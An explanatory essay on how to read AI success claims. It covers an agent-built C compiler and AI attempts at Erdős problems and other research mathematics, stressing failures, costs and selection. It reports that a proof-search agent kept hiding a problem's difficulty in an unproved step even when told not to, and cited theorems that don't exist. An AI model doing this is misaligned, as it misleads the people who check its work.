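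Carlini's most important intervention came when the agents got stuck on Linux. Building the kernel is a single huge task, so all 16 agents kept finding the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. To break up the task, Carlini's software compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC, a long-established C compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the software could narrow the search. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

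Few software projects are as easy to check as a C compiler, which has a precise specification, large public sets of tests and an existing program that gives the right answers. Although the agents had no internet access, the model had very probably seen the source code of other compilers in training. Success at this task is therefore weaker evidence that agents can build software whose owner can't say exactly what it should do.

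Carlini lists the compiler's faults himself. The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisation turned off. An early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors needs code that fits in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60, so it "simply cheats", in Carlini's words, and calls GCC for that stage. The demonstration video also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program.

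Because Anthropic published the compiler's code, outsiders could test it on programs that neither Carlini nor the agents had chosen. Regehr (2026) cites a test with Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to expose compiler bugs. The compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. The 95% confidence intervals for these failure rates are 8% to 22% and 2% to 11%.

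Carlini had reported a 99% pass rate on most standard test suites. The agents had worked on the compiler until it passed those tests, so the figure overstates how well it would do on new ones. The random programs are deliberately strange, so ordinary code would probably trigger fewer errors. Regehr, a computer scientist, considers the compiler better than anything a student would write for a course but much worse than professional compilers.

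*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) is a review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift. Willison (2026) describes him as "generally impressed".

The published compiler proves that a team of Opus 4.6 agents could build it with these tests and this budget, but it doesn't show how often repeated attempts would succeed. Carlini didn't claim otherwise. He said he wanted to find what models "can just barely achieve" to prepare for what they will later do reliably.

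### Success on longer tasks

Agents have improved greatly since Answer.AI's trial and now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Devin's failure in 2024 at a job that took a programmer 90 minutes is therefore weak evidence of what current systems can do.

A single success rate hides this kind of progress, because it depends on how long the tasks are. A better measure starts by timing skilled people on a range of tasks. Testers then run the agent on the same tasks and find the length at which it succeeds half the time. In the simplest model, the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work. If it succeeds half the time on tasks of length $H$, its success rate on a task of length $h$ is

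$$p(h) = 0.5^{h/H}.$$

| Time a skilled person needs | Success rate, H = 1 hour | Success rate, H = 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% |
| 40 hours | under 0.1% | 3% |

The two agents would be hard to tell apart in a film of a 15-minute task. On an eight-hour task, the better agent succeeds 128 times as often, so a success is far more informative if viewers know how many attempts preceded it. A developer with the weaker agent would need about 180 attempts at the eight-hour task for a 50% chance of at least one success.

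The model's predictions are too pessimistic for agents that notice and fix their own mistakes. The compiler would have taken one person far longer than 40 hours, but the agents finished it because the tests caught many errors before they could ruin the project. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, and an agent may do a long routine conversion more reliably than a short job with vague instructions.

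Data from customers' projects are plentiful but harder to interpret. Amplifying (2026) found that the projects' owners had accepted 70.4% of the 83,590 public pull requests, or proposed code changes, that Devin opened between 24 August and 18 October 2026. With so many cases, the margin of error from chance is about 0.3 percentage points.

The 15% and 70% figures don't measure success on the same kind of work. Customers have had two years to learn which jobs suit Devin, and they give it those jobs. The count leaves out runs that end without a proposed change, and an owner may accept a change that contains a bug or reject a good one that is no longer needed. It also excludes private company projects, where much of Devin's paid work takes place. The overall rate doesn't show how long the accepted changes would have taken a person. If most were small repairs, Devin could reach 70% overall and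 still have a low success rate on day-long tasks.

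## Erdős problems and the search for a success rate

Mathematicians have a public list of hundreds of unsolved Erdős problems, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. Testers of software agents usually have to invent their own tasks, and they often disagree about whether an agent finished one. In October 2025 people began announcing AI solutions to Erdős problems, but counts of the failures came later.

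Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, a lot of them about whole numbers and networks. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site had 1,217 problems in September 2026, 652 of them unsolved.

Some of these problems have become central to subfields, and Erdős offered cash prizes for a number of them. Others are side remarks that nobody followed up. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of what "open" means on the site, which is roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

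### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, then at Columbia University, thought problem #339 looked too easy to still be open. He typed it into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then looked for more. Their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems whose published solutions the website had missed.

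Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found papers he didn't know about, and Weil deleted the post, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The announcement described the task wrongly, as Google's Gemini video did, so a count of failed searches wouldn't have corrected it.

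Finding a forgotten paper is still useful. According to Scientific American, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column by February 2026, mostly through literature searches.

In January 2026 mathematicians accepted a solution as an AI system's own work. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January. He had used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, which writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. His proof settled one reading of an ambiguously worded problem, and another proof two days later settled the problem as mathematicians understood it. A contributor with a record of finding earlier solutions searched for an earlier solution to this problem and found none.

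The same two systems also solved #397 that month. This time, someone noticed that the problem was a variant of one from a 2012 test used to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both proofs were correct, but only one was new, and a proof checker could not have shown that.

### Tao's warning and a database of attempts

The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports several warnings he attached to it. The problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and a problem that stayed open for 50 years may have had no one working on it. He also warned against inferring a success rate from the solutions on the list, because people rarely report failures.

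Tao also noticed that solutions tended to be simpler when the AI system had done more of the work. He attributed this partly to selection. An autonomous system can try hundreds of obscure problems with little effort, so its successes come mostly from the easy ones, while mathematicians who guide a model choose problems they care about.

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. In January 2026 it showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, with the successes clustered among easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The database includes only recorded attempts, so the true rate may have been lower.

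Tao separately estimated that the tools of the time could solve 1% to 2% of the open problems with minimal human help. His estimate is a share of problems (about seven to fourteen of them), whereas the database gives a share of attempts, so the two numbers needn't agree. If everyone had spent that month on the dozen easiest problems, the database's success rate would have been much higher with the same models.

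### Google DeepMind's run over 700 problems

Google DeepMind had tried the whole list by then. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems then marked open. They had too few experts to read 700 proofs, so a part of the system that checks arguments in ordinary language first filtered out the answers it marked as wrong. Mathematicians graded the rest.

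| Stage | Number | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that the AI checker considered possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| New, as far as the team could find | 4 | 0.6% |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers proved something other than what Erdős had asked, often something trivial. Some of the listed problems contained copying errors or omissions. More often, Aletheia interpreted a technical term differently from the website because nobody had given it the site's definitions. Better instructions might therefore have produced more useful answers from the same model.

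Nine of the 13 meaningful answers were to problems that people had already solved. Aletheia found the published solution in five cases and apparently worked out the answer on its own in the other four. One of these, #1089, was answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose writers don't seem to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem.

Only 4 of the 63 technically correct answers, or 6%, were new solutions to the intended problem. A search over a long list of problems tends to find its mistakes, since a misworded or already solved problem is usually easier than a truly open one. Lean wouldn't have helped, because it checks whether a proof fits the statement, not whether the statement matches the intended problem or the result is new.

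The number of new solutions also kept shrinking, from nine at one point in the team's checks to five in *From Solvers to Research* (2026) and four in the revised version of the DeepMind paper. Feng and colleagues say that every reduction came from finding earlier literature, not mathematical errors. In their experts' view, none of the four would justify a research paper, and some are at the level of student exercises.

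Neither 1.9% nor 0.6% is quite a success rate. Nobody read the 488 answers that the AI checker rejected, and some may have been right. The 700 problems also included an unknown number that weren't really open. One of the four new solutions, to #1051, comes from a second run. Four of the five mathematicians who graded the first answer accepted it, but the group couldn't agree whether one step needed more justification, so the team used another output. The team disclosed this and published both answers.

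### A formal search over 353 statements

Another Google DeepMind team dealt with the shortage of readers by requiring Lean proofs. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, gave their agent a statement in Lean followed by "sorry", which marks a missing proof. The agent drafted a proof, read Lean's error messages and revised the draft. The team allowed up to 3,000 such sessions before giving up on a problem.

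The agent attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems in a public collection and resolved nine, or 2.5% (Wilson interval 1.3% to 4.8%). The same agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, or 9%. Most of the difference is probably due to the choice of conjectures.

The failures the team sampled show why the checker mattered. The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one minor-looking step that restated the problem in slightly different words, then left that step unproved. It kept doing this even when told not to. Other drafts relied on "known" theorems that don't exist. A reader of an ordinary written proof could easily miss either fault, but Lean rejects a proof with a gap.

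The nine successes still needed interpretation. For two problems, the agent first proved a statement about one kind of density when Erdős had probably meant another, so the team had to correct the wording and run the agent again. Bloom later reviewed the results with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, the group behind FrontierMath, and they found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems. Four of those were unambiguously resolved, a fifth was resolved on some readings, and two remained open because the agent had settled only a part or a variant.

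Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. With nine successes in 353, the agent worked through about 39 statements for each one it resolved. At $300 a statement, each resolution would cost nearly $12,000, including the failures.

They also report that a much simpler agent solved all nine problems, at a higher cost on the harder ones. They tried it only on these nine, which the full agent had already solved. The result shows that the extra machinery wasn't necessary for those problems, but not which agent would have solved more of the 353.

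### FrontierMath Erdős

By the summer of 2026, AI systems had also settled a few famous problems, but developers still said little about how many attempts that had taken. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complained that "successes are announced and failures are not" and that developers often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing cost or the human help. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom took four shortcomings from Tao's essay, added the lack of comparisons between models, and designed a test to address all five.

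| Shortcoming of announced solutions | What the test does about it |
|---|---|
| Developers announce successes and not failures | Fixes 68 conjectures in advance and reports a result for every one |
| Developers don't disclose attempts or costs | Allows one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours |
| Mathematicians may have guided the model | Runs the model alone, in published software |
| The solution may already be in the literature | Uses only problems that were open in August 2026 |
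| Nobody compares models on the same problems | Gives every model the same 68 conjectures |

Bloom chose the conjectures, looking for the hardest and most interesting open problems. He included only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He calls the choice "very personal and subjective", but it excludes most of the forgotten side remarks that had made earlier counts hard to interpret.

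A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It works without internet access but has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program then checks that the model has proved exactly the statement it received, without redefining a term or assuming the result, so a guess has practically no chance of passing.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 2.9% (Wilson interval 0.8% to 10%). The other four models tested, two older ones from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1), resolved none. For each of these four, the exact upper limit on the success rate is about 4.3%, so the test doesn't rule out that one of them has the same success rate as Astra on problems like these.

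Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a resolution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by 3%. The same interval gives a cost between about $3,000 and $37,000. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the test contains somewhat less information than 68 unrelated problems would. Seven of the conjectures concern one type of number set, and three are rival answers to a single question.

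The budget affected the score. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the test ran, so Epoch AI calculated its spending at an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones. Failed attempts therefore ran until they had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved a third conjecture at a true cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it exceeded the $300 limit. With a $450 limit, the score would have been 3 out of 68. Adamczewski and Bloom also note that the model was shown the wrong balance while it worked and might have paced itself differently with the right one.

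Choosing only open problems lowers the score because it excludes those that AI systems have already solved. By August 2026, AI systems had been working through Bloom's list for months, and he estimated that they had already solved three to five problems of this calibre. Adding these to both the numerator and the denominator would give a score between 7% and 10%, though that would mix different systems with unknown numbers of attempts.

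### The same problems, several times over

Epoch AI then ran Astra on the same conjectures again, but less systematically. Some attempts had bigger budgets, the agent's setup varied, and some conjectures got more attempts than others. Adamczewski and Bloom say these results are not a benchmark score. The results are still some of the best public evidence on whether an AI system's mathematical successes repeat.

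| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | |

Together that is 14 successes in 192 attempts, or about 7%. Suppose Astra really had a 7.3% chance on every attempt, whatever the problem. The probability of six successes in six attempts at #74 would then be

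$$\left(\frac{14}{192}\right)^6 \approx 1.5\times10^{-7},$$

or about one in 6.7 million. Even if all 61 conjectures had had six attempts, the chance that any of them would show six out of six would be less than one in 100,000. At the other end of the table, 172 straight failures would have a probability of about one in 450,000. So the success rate differs sharply from problem to problem, and the 7% describes hardly any of them.

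Budget differences can't explain this. Every success on #74 and #126 cost less than $300, while failed attempts in the benchmark run cost nearly twice that. The 7% is also inflated because the easiest conjecture got the most attempts. Weighting all 61 conjectures equally lowers it to about 5%.

Astra therefore resembles the model in Dragoi and colleagues' comparison that always solves the same problems more than the one that has an equal chance of solving each problem. A buyer who reran the original test would probably see 2 out of 68 again, with the same two problems solved. The interval of 0.8% to 10% instead estimates how the model would do on other problems that Bloom might have picked.

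The repeats also make the comparison between models much more convincing. Luck could reasonably explain the benchmark run alone, because if Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally good, two successes between them would both have gone to Astra about a quarter of the time. But Astra then solved #74 and #126 in all eight further attempts, while the other four models had failed on both. If all the models had been equally likely to succeed, eight successes for Astra and eight failures for the rest would occur about once in 12,870 times. This figure is rough because the setup varied, but luck is now an unlikely explanation.

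The one-in-three results are less reliable. A conjecture gets its own row in the table only if at least one attempt succeeded, so any conjecture listed there with three attempts will show a success rate of at least one in three. If the true rate for #548 were 10%, it would still have had a 27% chance of getting into the table. For the unsolved conjectures, three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, and would happen about 30% of the time even if Astra could solve the problem a third of the time. There may well be another conjecture like #548 among the 56.

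A larger budget for each attempt may also have mattered more than luck. All four successes on #1, #548 and #571 cost over $300, so none would have counted under the original limit. Adamczewski and Bloom's extra runs can't separate the effect of more attempts from that of a larger budget for each, and they suggest that someone should measure the two separately.

All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved. The cost doesn't weaken the proofs. Conjecture #1, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different groups of members have the same sum. Erdős believed that such a set could be at most a fixed number of times denser than the powers of two. Astra's disproof shows that there is no such limit.

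The repeated solutions also varied. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of #74 and three among the four proofs of #126. A model that had found one idea by luck, or memorised one, would be unlikely to produce that variety.

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came in a single OpenAI release that month. The 25% solved includes solutions by anyone, with any number of attempts and any amount of money, so it can't be compared with Astra's 3% as a later score on the same test. It does show that many of the conjectures that a $300 attempt failed to solve in August could be solved by somebody a few weeks later.

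### First Proof

Until someone solves an open problem, nobody knows whether it is slightly or far beyond a model's reach. The First Proof project avoids this uncertainty by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try them (*First Proof*, 2026).

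Even then, part of an answer to one question turned up in an archived copy of the website of the mathematician who had contributed the question. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that checking was hard because "90 percent of the time" a model comes up with a solution and sounds confident about it.

In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published an internal model's answers to all ten questions and judged at least five likely to be correct. It had first thought a sixth was correct too, but withdrew that claim after outsiders examined the answer. Readers could see every question OpenAI attempted, which is more than most announcements offer, but not every attempt. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some questions they published "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". The Stack's *OpenAI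 teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* adds that staff didn't keep clear records of the transcripts.

For the next batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Each of four systems had one run on all ten problems, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. The runs produced 39 answers because a technical fault left one system with only nine. About 30 specialists refereed the answers, with two or three assigned to each and the systems' names hidden. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

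For seven of the ten problems, the referees rated at least one answer flawless or in need of only minor revisions. This score combines the results of four systems. Four systems that each solved a random 26% of the problems would together solve about 70% of them. Here, combining the results added little, since the best system alone got six or seven right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

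The referees' reports contain details that a Lean check would have missed. The systems tended to explain routine steps at length and the hardest ones only briefly. Three systems solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had published for a similar one, and several answers copied his terminology and even his labels without citing him. But on another problem, one system found a new approach that impressed the referees.

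Later claims about the same ten problems deserve less weight. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten. Ansatz's passes rest on the study's own criterion rather than on blind referees, and one is for a partial result. The paper also appeared four months after First Proof published the human solutions.

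Each batch has only ten problems, so a score of seven gives a confidence interval of 40% to 89% for the success rate. Abouzaid and colleagues planned a similar third batch for August to October 2026.

Scores on First Proof's second batch were much higher than on FrontierMath Erdős. The best system in that batch got at least six of the ten problems right, while GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any the First Proof organisers had tested, resolved two of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. Both tests use research mathematics that the models can't have memorised, and both include failures in their results. But First Proof problems are guaranteed to have a fairly short proof, while the problems Bloom picked for FrontierMath Erdős had mostly withstood decades of work. FrontierMath Erdős also requires the proof in Lean, and writing that can be a far bigger job than finding the proof. Epoch AI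 gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had settled in 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but that took 1.2 million lines in Lean.

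## OpenAI's announcements of solved mathematical problems in 2026

Epoch AI fixed its set of 68 conjectures before it tested any model, so its failures were as visible as its successes. OpenAI started from its successes, announcing one famous result in May 2026, ten results on 1 August and results on 372 problems on 6 October. It gave the number of problems tried only with the October announcement.

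| | May | August | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with results | 1 | 10 | 372 |
| Problems tried | A collection of Erdős problems, size not given | Not given | About 4,000 |
| Computation | Success rates at several levels, for this problem only | Roughly $2,000 | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Model's reasoning | Abridged version | A narration for each result | Summaries for 10 results |
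| Proofs in Lean | Yes, in a separate public repository | All ten | 42% of results |

### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to place $n$ points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 Erdős found a more finely spaced grid with about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $C$ is a constant. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the exponent would always fall towards 1 as $n$ grows.

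On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's construction has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof before the announcement. A public code repository, plby's *Erdos90*, contains a Lean version of the proof.

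OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems but didn't say how many it contained. If this was the only problem the model solved, its success rate would be 5% for a collection of 20 and 0.2% for a collection of 500.

After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computation. This was useful because new attempts remove the luck of the first run. MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?* repeats an unconfirmed claim that an OpenAI model succeeded in about 48% of attempts. If that is right, the disproof was not just luck. But OpenAI measured the rate on a problem it already knew a model could solve, so even an exact figure would be little evidence about the rest of the collection.

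Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who helped check the proof, told Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "got lucky" in hitting on a problem where experts had overlooked something. He meant that the luck lay in which problem the model worked on, rather than in one attempt happening to succeed. Most experts had believed Erdős's conjecture and tried to prove it, and the tools for a disproof already existed. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that the experts who checked the answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Litt added that such cases might turn out to be "not that rare", and the next two announcements suggest that he was right.

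According to Scientific American, OpenAI's team asked the model whether Erdős was right. The wording matters because a prompt to look for a counterexample would have given away what most experts had missed. The outside mathematicians saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, which was enough to check the proof but not to judge how the model found it.

### Ten results in August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described solutions or new bounds for ten problems in fields from sphere packing to quantum complexity. An internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model at the time, produced the results. Staff turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote each proof in Lean.

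OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost "roughly $2,000" at the prices of its existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The original wording reads as a total for all ten, or about $200 each, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported it that way. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) took it to mean under $2,000 per problem. He also remarked that there was no information on how many problems had cost that much without being solved.

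Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company "did try other major problems without success" and hadn't spent a lot on each one, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post on the thezvi blog. He didn't say how many other problems it tried. If a failed problem costs as much as a solved one, the cost per solution is the cost per problem multiplied by the total number tried and divided by the ten solved.

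| Problems tried | Share solved | Cost per solution at $200 a problem | Cost per solution at $2,000 a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $200 | $2,000 |
| 100 | 10% | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $20,000 | $200,000 |

Brown's remark rules out the top row. The costs in the other rows may be too low, because a model can stop when it finds a proof but may use its whole budget when it doesn't. With 100 problems tried, $200 for each success and $400 for each failure, each solution would cost $3,800 instead of $2,000. None of these figures includes staff time or the cost of developing Astra.

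Epoch AI's test of a pre-release version of Astra gives a rough idea of which row is closest. Astra resolved 2 of 68 conjectures, and at that rate ten solutions would take about 340 problems. Given the confidence interval for the rate, the number could be anywhere between 100 and 1,250, and OpenAI's problems may well have been easier or harder than Epoch AI's.

### Another model on the same ten problems

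Within a day of the August announcement, the mathematician Levent Alpöge reported solving five of the ten problems with Anthropic's model Fable, which he had earlier used to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. He said Fable had worked autonomously, with a generic prompt and no internet access. The two models seem to have found basically the same argument on only one problem, Ehrhart's volume conjecture. Gary Marcus took the result as proof that OpenAI should have had a control group.

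He has a point, and the thezvi post also argues that OpenAI should have given Sol the same problems and a similar budget. But Alpöge's count doesn't establish which model is better, because OpenAI had listed only Astra's successes, which guaranteed Astra a score of ten out of ten. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of solving any problem, independently of each other. The second model will then solve about half of the problems the first one solved, which is what Fable did. A fair comparison would also include problems that Fable can solve and Astra can't.

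Fable's five out of ten also doesn't mean it can solve half of all major open problems, because a similar system had just solved every problem on the list for a modest sum. Before August, a mathematician deciding which problem to spend a few hundred dollars on didn't know which ones such a system could solve. Henry Yuen, who had worked for years on one of the ten problems, wrote that he had tried GPT-5.5 on it a month earlier without much progress, an attempt that became public only because another model succeeded.

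Mathematicians also objected to how OpenAI described the results. The announcement said that the problems had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. Scientific American reports that the proof of a new sphere-packing bound relied on an argument from a 2016 paper without crediting it, and that the key step in another proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI later corrected the announcement. This does not make the theorems any less true, but in those two cases Astra had started much closer to the answer than readers of the original announcement would have thought.

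### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

The October release was far larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems.

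OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation used for a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. By their count, OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

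The table below gives the rate and cost for three definitions of success. The costs are based on the assumption that each of the 4,000 problems used as much computation as the average result.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 | Pro hours per success | Rough cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% | 32 | $1,100 to $11,000 |
| A claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% | 51 | $1,700 to $17,000 |
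| A complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% | 77 | $2,600 to $26,000 |

The last two groups overlap by an unknown amount, since a Lean proof can be complete even if it settles only a special case. Between 18 and 156 results are both full solutions and complete in Lean. The 3.9% is also a minimum for correct results, because a proof without a Lean version may still be correct, and OpenAI said it would add more Lean versions.

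OpenAI's September work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, is a rare case where the company itself disclosed how many tokens went to failures. Willison quotes its statement that the agents used about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes, the one they solved. The total was about 2.3 times the tokens used on the solved problem. In October the ratio was nearly 11, if failed problems used as many tokens as solved ones.

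The 4,000 figure counts problems, not attempts. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That statement describes the successful runs, and the same problems could have had other runs. If the model had four attempts at each problem, 9.3% would be its pass@4, and its average success rate per attempt could be as low as 2.3%.

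OpenAI published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the results. If it chose those ten because they were interesting or tidy, their prompts may not show how much help the prompts usually gave.

### The zeta function, and the first corrections

The release's most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, still unproved that October, is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved in 199 pages that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing part of the region where they could lie.

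Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI didn't obtain this result by its standard procedure, and they infer that it took much more than three hours of computation. Removing it hardly affects the overall rate, since 371 out of 4,000 is also 9.3%. But this is the most impressive theorem, and the average cost of a few hundred dollars doesn't show what a result of this kind costs.

The zeta proof has a Lean version whose statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, so it is unlikely to prove the wrong thing. By 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the original problems. The Erdős problems showed that a correct Lean proof is most likely to mislead when its statement doesn't match the original problem.

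On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Even if the three withdrawals removed three whole problems from the list, the rate would fall only to 9.2%. Four days is very little time to read 722 papers, so the number of errors found by then is a minimum. Henry Wilton, who works on several of the problems, expected the checking to take months.

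The withdrawals also show that the results aren't independent. The solution of a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, for example, relies on two other new results from the same release. Treating the 4,000 problems as independent trials gives a 95% interval of about 8.4% to 10.2% for the success rate, which is too narrow if one mistake can invalidate several results.

### An earlier rate of 45%

Leech and colleagues call the October rate "insanely impressive" but note that it is lower than the 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. They don't say which problems the 45% covered, but the figure may come from the Navier–Stokes announcement. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted on 21 September, OpenAI linked to that announcement's passage on open problems and said that its new model had resolved more than 100 of them.

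Without the list of problems, nobody can tell whether the fall from 45% to 9.3% is due to changes in the model, the budget or the choice of problems. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI first tried 220 promising problems and solved 100, or 45%, and that the 4,000 include those 220. The model would then have solved 272 of the other 3,780, or 7%. The overall rate would have dropped to 9.3% because the later problems suited the model less well, even though the model had not changed.

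### What the number of failures changes

Concerns about lucky selection don't affect whether the zeta function has a zero with real part 0.9. The proof settles that question because it was translated into Lean and checked, and nobody could guess 199 pages of argument that pass such a check.

A mathematician deciding whether to pay for an attempt at another problem needs to know how many attempts failed. The overall success rate of 9.3%, or 5.9% for full solutions, is a fair estimate only for a problem that resembles the 4,000. The rate also varied widely between fields. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the list included almost all the major open problems in his field. For such problems 9.3% was much too low, so the rate in some other fields must have been below average.

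The roughly 3,630 remaining problems are probably harder for this model than the original 4,000. A second pass would yield about 337 more results if each attempt had the same 9.3% chance whatever the problem, and none if the model always solved the same problems and never the others. Epoch AI's repeated runs of Astra point to something in between, since Astra kept solving the same two conjectures but also solved three new ones, all with larger budgets.

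Forecasts of progress suffer most from not knowing how many problems were tried. Between August and October, the number of published results rose 37-fold, from ten to 372. If OpenAI tried 100 problems in August, its success rate fell from 10% to 9.3%, and the increase in results came from trying more problems. If it tried 1,000, the rate rose ninefold, from 1% to 9.3%. The problems may also have become harder or easier, so the rates would be difficult to compare even if both were known. Repeated tests on a fixed list of problems measure progress much better.

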